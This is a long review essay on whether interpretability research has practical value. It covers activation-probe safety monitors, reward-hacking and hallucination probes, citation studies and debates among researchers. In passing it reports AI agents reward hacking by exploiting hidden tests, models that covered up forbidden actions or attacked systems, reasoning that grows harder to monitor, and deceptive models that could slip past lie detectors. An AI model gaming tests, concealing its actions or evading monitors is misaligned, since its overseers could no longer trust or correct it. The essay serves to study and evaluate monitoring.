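Anthropic's figures come from live traffic, but its two accounts describe the test differently. The announcement refers to a month of "deployment" on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, while the paper calls it a "shadow deployment" from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a system usually scores real conversations without acting on the scores, so 0.05% is probably the share it would have refused.

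OpenAI uses activation probes to monitor its own agents. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model-based reviewer, two further layers of automated investigation and a human response. All three companies are describing their own safeguards, and outsiders cannot check how much harm the probes have prevented.

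### Reward hacking

A monitor can also look for misbehaviour by the model itself, such as reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it gets a good score through a shortcut, like finding the answer key, instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a direction in activation space that accompanies this behaviour. The researchers computed it as the difference between average activations, using simple, artificial code examples.

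They then looked for the internet text that activated the direction most strongly. One passage described computer makers tuning machines to do well on speed tests. Another described a program that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into maps and back, and cheated by hiding information in the maps. Neither passage resembles the code examples, which suggests that the direction represents something like gaming a measure. But the strongest matches don't show what else activates the direction more weakly.

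Goodfire studied three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. Its examples of reward hacking include recognising that a task is an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution. A model can think about hidden tests and still solve the problem honestly, so these percentages may include many runs that a developer wouldn't call cheating.

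The high rate also makes detection scores harder to interpret. If 80% of runs involve cheating, a monitor that flags every run is right 80% of the time, but it would be useless on traffic where cheating is rare.

Goodfire reports that its probes catch cases that a language model misses when it reads the agents' written reasoning, which supports using both. Showing that the probes are the better monitor would also require counting the cases that only the language model catches and comparing the two at the same false alarm rate. An outside test would be especially useful because Goodfire has a commercial interest. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* uses a related method, applying linear classifiers to SAE features to estimate reward hacking at each token, and tests it on several families of fine-tuned models.

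Such a monitor could eventually improve the model as well as the system around it. Goodfire suggests using its alarms to find broken or impossible training tasks that encourage cheating, then fixing them before training continues. This would put less pressure on the model to evade the probe than using the probe as a reward would. The company is still researching whether the approach works.

### Invented names and dates

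Hallucination probes are less ready for products. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had several open models write long factual answers. Claude 4 Sonnet then used web search to mark which names, dates, citations and similar details it could confirm. The researchers trained probes on these labels to score each token as the model writes it.

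A linear probe scored 0.87 for Llama-3.3-70B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A version that also fine-tunes the model slightly with LoRA scored 0.90. Semantic entropy, the most highly regarded alternative, samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. It scored 0.71 despite needing far more computation. On short trivia questions, the scores were closer, and a simple measure of the model's uncertainty beat the linear probe for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

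These scores make the probes look better than they would seem in use. Suppose an answer contains 100 checkable details, 20 of them invented. If the better probe were set to flag 10% of the true details, it would catch about 14 of the invented ones and wrongly flag 8 true ones. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model whenever the probe gave a high score. They could not meaningfully reduce false answers without losing about half of the correct ones, and they conclude that the method isn't reliable enough for production.

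Some of the errors may be in the labels. When the researchers planted mistakes in passages from Wikipedia, their labelling method found 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged details as mistakes.

The probes did nearly as well on text that other models had written, so they can't depend mainly on one model's internal signs of uncertainty. They may be detecting the kinds of detail that models tend to invent. A company that can't see a model's activations could run the model's text through an open model and probe that one instead. But it would lose most of the savings in compute, because the open model has to process all the text.

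### Whether probes are an interpretability success

Few other results in the field are as close to practical use as the Claude cascade, which also meets every requirement for a success. Researchers knew that activations carry information about harmful content, so they trained a probe, measured its effect, and compared the result with a cascade that reads only text. The comparison, which includes a month of real traffic, shows a large saving at roughly equal protection.

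However, the finding behind the Gemini monitor is modest, and Marks's narrow definition of interpretability excludes probes used this way. Training a small classifier on a network's internal features is also a common engineering technique, so a team could have built the same monitor without trying to understand how Gemini represents a cyberattack.

Google DeepMind came close to demonstrating this. Kramár and colleagues gave a basic probe to AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. After about 2,500 attempts, it had produced a design that performed about as well as the windowed probe, and had independently arrived at the idea of using the highest scores. Some of the later programs contained comments about "Holographic Attention" that the researchers found hard to understand.

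The case for giving the field some credit rests more on its people and tools. Anthropic says its probes build on its interpretability research, and researchers first used linear probes in 2016, to study what a network's layers contain. Five people who worked on the Gemini probes also helped write the essay in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained why it had moved from reverse-engineering to problems of direct practical use. Interpretability researchers were used to reading activations, unlike many other engineers. This is evidence that the field has produced useful methods, but little evidence that explaining a model's mechanisms makes it safer.

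The model itself is also no safer, and anyone who has a copy of the weights can run it without the probe.

### Monitoring as written reasoning becomes less revealing

Models' written reasoning is becoming less revealing, which now gives developers a reason besides cost to want these monitors. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, which draws on the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release model tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

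Reading transcripts is also expensive. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis of the Hugging Face incident, which left about 1,300 transcripts, according to Hall and Thompson's *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026). A routine monitor would need far less analysis per transcript, but it would have to cover far more transcripts.

None of this shows that probes can fill the gap. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. The probes tested so far still miss some attacks, do worse on inputs unlike their training data, and may need retraining whenever the model changes. They also learn from labelled examples, which a person or a language model can supply for weapons and cyberattacks by reading the text. If a model's bad intentions never appear in its text, developers will struggle both to find examples to train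 a probe on and to check whether its alarms are right.

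## Citation studies, surveys and the verdicts of researchers

Experiments and audits usually cover a single method or model, so some researchers have tried to judge interpretability as a whole by counting how often other papers cite it and asking people whether it has affected their work. The results show that interpretability papers have many readers and give them ideas, but are much weaker evidence that any model got better. People who know the field well have drawn opposite conclusions from the same record.

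### What the citations show

The largest citation study is *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024), which covers natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Its network of 185,384 papers includes every paper published from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading NLP conferences, along with the papers that these cited or that cited them.

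A few famous papers get most of the citations in any subject, so instead of comparing totals, the researchers estimated how often a random paper on one topic has more citations than a random paper on another from the same year. In 2023, an interpretability paper had more citations than a machine translation paper 57.1% of the time. Only papers on ethics and on large language models had more citations than interpretability papers more often than they had fewer. Most citations to interpretability papers came from work on other topics, but this was not unusual.

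Researchers mostly cite the best-known interpretability papers as background, whereas they mostly cite the best-known papers on other topics for their methods. Of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability, 28 were not strongly influenced by any interpretability paper. Mosbach and colleagues infer that interpretability findings probably didn't drive the most influential work, though the other 22 papers were strongly influenced by at least one interpretability paper. These counts rely on citations that Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, labels "highly influential", and the label doesn't establish that anyone changed a design because of a finding.

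Orgad and colleagues, who include two members of Mosbach's team, summarise the study as showing that the field's influence is mostly conceptual. They write that most citations don't credit interpretability with a change to training, architecture or evaluation. Mosbach's team is more positive in the original study. Over a third of the papers on other topics that were strongly influenced by interpretability work proposed new methods. The team offers these as counterexamples to the claim that interpretability doesn't influence modelling improvements.

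Both descriptions can be true, because the second covers only papers that the researchers selected for being strongly influenced by the field. It also defines the field broadly, as any work that aims at a deeper understanding of how NLP systems behave or work inside. One example is a group of bias-reduction methods that cite datasets of stereotypes. Those datasets test what a model outputs, so a study that separated work on internals from behavioural testing would count them as part of the ordinary baseline.

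### What researchers say about their own work

Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people in NLP, 61% of whom didn't work on interpretability. Of those outsiders, 60% said the field gave them research ideas and 65% said it changed their picture of what models can and can't do. Only nine of the 138 said it had no effect on their work. Most agreed that NLP would have progressed more slowly over the previous five years without interpretability findings, but few thought progress would have been impossible.

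The answers varied with the kind of work. Among respondents, 72% called interpretability very important for research on bias, and 63% said the same for research on reasoning. For engineering large language models, where a finding would most directly change a model, 31% called it unimportant, the highest share for any of the five areas in the survey.

People who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than outsiders did. They may know its weaknesses better, and they also read ordinary papers, while outsiders may see only the few famous ones.

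The sample is a poor guide to industry, because 41% of respondents were PhD students and only one was a practitioner in industry who didn't do research. One respondent also objected that the survey covered whether interpretability was useful, but not whether it was the best use of limited time and money. An experiment with no baseline has the same weakness, because almost any research is useful compared with doing nothing.

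A smaller count comes from a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. Orgad and colleagues report that for 21.8% of the submissions, at least one reviewer said the work was not actionable enough. This figure could understate the problem in the wider field, since researchers who submit to a workshop with that name have presumably tried to be actionable, and the share might be higher elsewhere. It could also overstate the problem, because a complaint from one reviewer was enough for a paper to be counted. If every paper had three reviewers and each independently complained about 8% of papers, about 22% of papers would receive at least one complaint.

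Orgad and colleagues put much of the blame on incentives. A new image classifier has to beat existing ones on a benchmark, whereas an interpretability paper can be accepted for introducing a new method without applying it, and reviewers may dismiss an application as "merely engineering". Engineers outside the field also need specialised software and detailed knowledge of a model's internals to try most of the methods. Many methods require access to the model's weights, so people outside the companies that develop the most powerful commercial models can't apply them to those models.

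### Work that leaves no citation

Citation counts miss work done inside companies. Mosbach's counts also miss much of the published work on mechanistic interpretability, because the starting set left out the main machine-learning conferences, the forum LessWrong and Anthropic's online reports.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of informal research notes, describes how the company's researchers usually use SAEs. They find a transcript in which a model behaves worryingly, look for important features that were active in it, and then use those features for other purposes, for example as probes to monitor more transcripts. Citation studies can miss this kind of use, because an engineer who acts on what a probe flags doesn't have to cite anything.

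The same notes describe this as hard work, because even a short transcript can produce thousands or millions of feature activations, and many of the features concern grammar or particular words. The proposed solution is an SAE trained on the average activations of a whole conversation turn. In a test of both kinds of SAE on a small open model, a language model judge chose the new features as the better description of the turn 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn from ten candidates only 74% of the time with the new features, against 95% with the old ones.

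These notes are good evidence that Anthropic uses SAEs, but weak evidence that using them has improved its models. They don't describe any comparison with reading the transcripts, and the company is reporting on its own work. The count also omits unpublished failures, because outsiders usually hear nothing when a developer tries a method and drops it. Including all in-house work could therefore make the field look either better or worse.

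### The critics' arguments

Some critics doubt that anyone needs interpretability. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people rarely want an explanation of a model for its own sake. They want to know things like whether its decisions are justified or whether it discriminates, and they can often find out in other ways. A bank that suspects its loan model of racial bias can send it matched applications and compare the answers. Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment supports her point in part, since behavioural tests were enough to find the bias, but an internal edit helped to remove it.

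In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), Stephen Casper asked whether an engineer with a real problem would choose interpretability tools, and found little evidence that one would. He complained that researchers tended to test their methods on toy problems, show their best examples and judge the results by intuition. He wanted the methods to compete at practical tasks, such as finding flaws deliberately planted in a network. He was asking for better research, not less of it, and the later auditing games and benchmarks largely meet that demand.

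Charbel-Raphaël Segerie went further in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), arguing that nearly all the proposed ways for the research to reduce the risk from advanced AI were weak or looked less promising than another approach. He thought, for instance, that finding a deceptive model by examining its internals was out of reach, and that it might be better to work on preventing deception from arising. He also warned that impressive pictures of a network's insides could give people a false sense of control.

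Hendrycks and Hiscott's 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers gives a reason to expect failure in principle. In a complex system, such as a brain or the weather, the behaviour of the whole depends on so many weak interactions that knowing the parts doesn't tell you much about it. A large language model takes up about a terabyte. An explanation short enough for a person to follow has to leave out nearly all of that, including details that may matter in an unusual case. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start from large-scale patterns in the activations, without first working out what each part does.

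Hendrycks and Hiscott argue against the older ambition of reverse-engineering a network, but their alternative also looks inside the model. Probes and steering don't require anyone to understand the network's parts, so the success of these methods on deployed systems doesn't undermine the argument.

### Whether networks can be understood

Potts responds to this kind of pessimism by arguing that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks ought to be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. This is only partly convincing. Weather models are also deterministic, and their designers know every equation in them, but nobody can predict next week's weather without running one.

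In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata presents direct evidence about legibility and argues that the field misread its early results. He helped produce some of the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts, but he now thinks that most of the mixing came from faults in old architectures and from crude tools. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, were easy to interpret. With standard architectural improvements and the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were.

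He tentatively estimates that about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, have one main job when he counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of an older model's neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

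If these figures hold up, they weaken the claim that large networks are hopelessly tangled. They don't yet answer Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument, which is about explaining a model's behaviour from its parts. A complete list of what a million neurons respond to still wouldn't explain why a model lied. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as a single job. He also works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools.

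A readable explanation may also be wrong. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis detected a response to the people's emotions, because it tested so many points in the brain that some seemed active by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, report that attribution, probing, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state how uncertain it is, and test it against specific alternatives. This would also apply to Cammarata's labels.

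### Potts's mixed verdict

Potts's August 2025 verdict carries some weight because he is a defender of the field. He thought interpretability had clearly made models more capable, mainly through the architectural changes he lists. He wrote that it had "not really come close" to its safety goal. Safety gains seemed to him to come mostly from behavioural tests, trial-and-error changes to training, and well-designed software around the model.

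He then asked what he would do if his own livelihood depended on judging the risk from a model. For the near term, he would pay large teams of people and AIs to attack the model, and rely on what they found. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expected behavioural tests to fail as the stakes rose and models faced more determined opponents. He advised the field to improve more models and to rely less on AI safety to justify its work.

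Two of the strongest safety cases came later. Anthropic published its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the following month and began testing a probe on live traffic that December. Neither made the model itself safer, so whether they would have changed his mind depends on what he would accept as a safety benefit.

### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was far more hopeful in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He described a future "MRI for AI", a scan that would find most of a model's faults, including a tendency to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix the faults, and scan it again. He said he would bet strongly on reaching this within five to ten years, and that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

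He was optimistic because Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and had begun to trace how features combine. For example, when a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates "Texas" and then "Austin". But he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts, of which 30 million would be about 3%. He also admitted that a gap remained between theory and practical value. His main evidence that it could be closed was an auditing game in which several teams found a planted fault, some with the help of interpretability tools.

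Amodei worried that AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would arrive before the scan was ready, perhaps as early as 2026 or 2027. He therefore wanted more researchers, rules requiring companies to disclose how they test models, and export controls on chips to China, which might give researchers another year or two. He thought it was too early for a law requiring such scans, since nobody could yet say what it should require. He openly hoped to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, so Anthropic had an interest in the forecast.

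### DeepMind's change of plan

By December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had given up reverse-engineering as its main aim. In explaining why, the team acknowledged its own mistakes. It had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features. Scores improved, but nobody could say how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful, so the team learned little from the improvement. It learned more by testing SAEs on tasks such as detecting harmful prompts, where simpler methods did better. The team still considers SAEs useful for discovering things nobody has thought to look for.

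The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of very advanced AI and picks a measurable task on today's models as a proxy. For example, researchers might train a model to keep a secret and then see who can extract it, to learn whether models can hide their intentions. They try prompting, reading the model's reasoning, steering and probes before more elaborate methods. Researchers can also follow their curiosity for a limited time, and the team aims to know within about two weeks whether an idea is working.

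The team says its plan assumes that very advanced AI may arrive fairly soon and that the first dangerous systems will probably resemble current ones. It argues that the next researcher to join should probably be more practical, since curiosity-driven work attracts plenty of people anyway. The team doesn't claim that reverse-engineering is useless or should stop, and its members disagree about how much undirected research is worth doing.

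Rough staffing estimates fit that last point. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Reverse engineering* estimates that 100 to 200 full-time researchers worked on that approach in 2025, while *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates 30 to 60 for pragmatic interpretability. The boundary between the two groups is vague, so the estimates are more useful for comparing their rough sizes than as headcounts.

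DeepMind's team introduces its approach with the example of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit, which came from Lindsey's team at Anthropic, a group that works somewhat differently. Lindsey's team picks an interesting behaviour, explores it freely with any available tools, and uses a measurable task mainly to check the result at the end. DeepMind's team calls Lindsey's unusually successful at this, but doubts that most researchers could do it without stricter limits.

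### Anthropic's change of plan

A year later Anthropic's team made a similar move. Lindsey writes that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year it has turned to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing some basic science on how models think and how training generalises.

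Lindsey's reasons are mostly about new demand, while DeepMind's were mostly about disappointing methods. Besides his concern that models now do more reasoning without writing it down, he points to models that attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Someone has to find out why models do this and explain it to the public, and the answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Developers also need to predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour.

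Difficulty also played a part. According to Lindsey, a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to reach. He says translating activations into text has gone better and now supports some of the monitors that Anthropic runs, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. That is some way short of the goal Amodei set for 2027, now weeks away. His longer forecast, of a working scan within five to ten years, runs to 2035 and could still come true. It is harder to be confident of that now, because the people who would build the scan have put shorter projects first.

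### The case for patience

Several researchers think that the practical turn is a mistake, or at least that it could go too far. David Bau of Northeastern University defended curiosity-driven research in 2025. Leo Gao of OpenAI argued the same year that the ambitious version of the field was making good progress, and compared understanding a network's mechanisms to using a proper debugger. Instead of guessing at the fault and testing the guesses one by one, a programmer with a debugger can see what the program is doing and may notice that several assumptions were wrong at once. Understanding the mechanisms would matter most when an innocent and a sinister explanation of a model's behaviour predict the same outputs.

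Richard Ngo, replying to DeepMind's announcement, objected to choosing research by its expected effects. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used, and might never have started if they had considered only projects likely to produce results within ten years. He worried that a generation of safety researchers had settled for small improvements without noticing that they had given up on understanding intelligence, though he said this applied less to DeepMind's team than to others. A critic answered that most progress comes from small improvements, so anyone who thinks that they can reduce the risk should prefer them. DeepMind's team concedes that the most important insights may come disproportionately from undirected work.

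Potts makes a related argument from history, noting that number theory looked useless until modern encryption and that people once mocked neural networks as a dead end. These examples show that a sceptic can be badly wrong, but they are a biased sample, because people rarely write histories of obscure subjects that stayed obscure. In interpretability, the key-value account of Transformer layers led to editing methods that careful fine-tuning later beat, which shows that an idea can help other researchers without giving developers the best tool.

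Defenders of long-term work also argue that task scores can mislead. A method may score badly at first and improve later, as steering with SAE features did once researchers chose the features better. A method can also score well without meeting its real goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that only recognises a model openly planning to lie. It would do very well on an easy test but miss a model that deceived people strategically. The team's remedy is to keep looking for ways in which the test fails to measure the real goal, and to replace the test when they find one, though this helps only with failures that somebody can imagine.

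Some people reject the demand that interpretability be useful. Several of Mosbach's respondents said they valued it as science, whether or not it improved performance. Most of the evidence about baselines wouldn't change their view, which is reasonable because they aren't promising better models.

### Measuring usefulness with decision theory

A poor score can mean that the explanation was bad, that the user ignored it, or that the task left little room for improvement. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Jessica Hullman argues that the criteria of DeepMind and of Orgad and colleagues are too loose to distinguish these causes. Besides requiring a "concrete task", she says, researchers should specify what the user is uncertain about, what the user can do, what information the user sees, how often each possible state of affairs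 occurs, and how they will score the result. They should also tell the user how they will score it, because in many studies people work towards one goal, or guess at it, and the researchers grade them on another.

With the task defined, one can calculate how well an ideal reasoner would do:

value of the information = best possible average score with it − best possible average score without it

Suppose half the models in a set were trained on toxic text, and an auditor has to identify them. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. If an ideal auditor could reach 80% from the material provided, that material can raise accuracy by 30 points. A human auditor who scores 60% without an explanation and 70% with one has gained 10 of the remaining 20 points. If the ideal were 61%, even a perfect explanation could add only one point to the human's 60%, so we couldn't judge the method by a disappointing result.

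Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an explanation computed from a model's input and answer can't help an ideal reasoner who already has both. It can only help real people notice information they already had. This seems right for someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer. It fits an audit less well, since activations also depend on the model's weights, which the auditor wants to learn about. Two models might give the same answer to the same question and still differ internally.

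Guo and colleagues tried the approach on old experiments and a new one. In one old experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that mattered to an AI's verdict raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlapped. Much of the benefit may therefore not have come from the explanation. In another, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations barely helped. Guo and colleagues calculate that these explanations added almost no useful information to what people already knew, so a short pilot study could have predicted the failure. They also cite a review of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found no significant improvement from adding explanations.

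In the new experiment, a small audit, the researchers trained one model on data that included toxic comments and another on data without them, then showed an auditor up to five of the SAE features that had been most important for a given text. The first three features contained almost all the useful information, yet the auditor gained only 2 percentage points of accuracy from three features and 4 points from five, well below what was possible. Because the auditor was a language model, Qwen3-14B, used in place of a person, the experiment is better evidence of how the measurement works than of how much SAEs help people.

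Hullman accepts that someone still has to choose the task, and that the choice is partly subjective. The method also needs a known right answer to score against. Planted faults supply one, but a developer looking for a fault nobody has imagined can't list the possibilities in advance. Decision theory also can't put a value on research that might prove useful in ten years unless someone is willing to guess the odds.

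### Disagreements about facts and about time

Some of these disputes are about facts, and researchers could settle them. One is whether neurons in large models have single, nameable functions. Other people can test the predictions that follow from Cammarata's labels on new text and compare the results with those from a random network. Another is whether models' written reasoning will keep revealing less. Developers can measure that with each release, and the answer affects how much anyone should pay for tools that read activations. A third is whether a given tool finds more faults than a good behavioural test for the same money.

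James Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report on the Hugging Face attack and found no mention of activations or interpretability. The investigators could not even question the main model. As far as the published reports show, nobody tried to use interpretability. People could easily mistake this missing test for proof that the field had nothing to offer in a crisis.

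DeepMind's team and its critics, by contrast, mostly agree about the facts. Both accept that full reverse-engineering is far off and that partial understanding has been useful. They disagree about how long to wait for a fuller understanding. A researcher who expects dangerous AI within a few years has little use for a theory that will take fifteen, however good. One who expects AI to change fundamentally before then may doubt that today's steering vectors will still work, and prefer to look for principles that will.

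Experience will eventually correct the forecasts behind these time horizons, although perhaps too late to help anyone choose. But if Hendrycks and Hiscott are right about complex systems, waiting won't help. Krishnan's challenge doesn't depend on dates either. Even if researchers learn to explain a network completely, a bank, a hospital or an AI developer will still have to ask whether it needed the explanation to get what it wanted.
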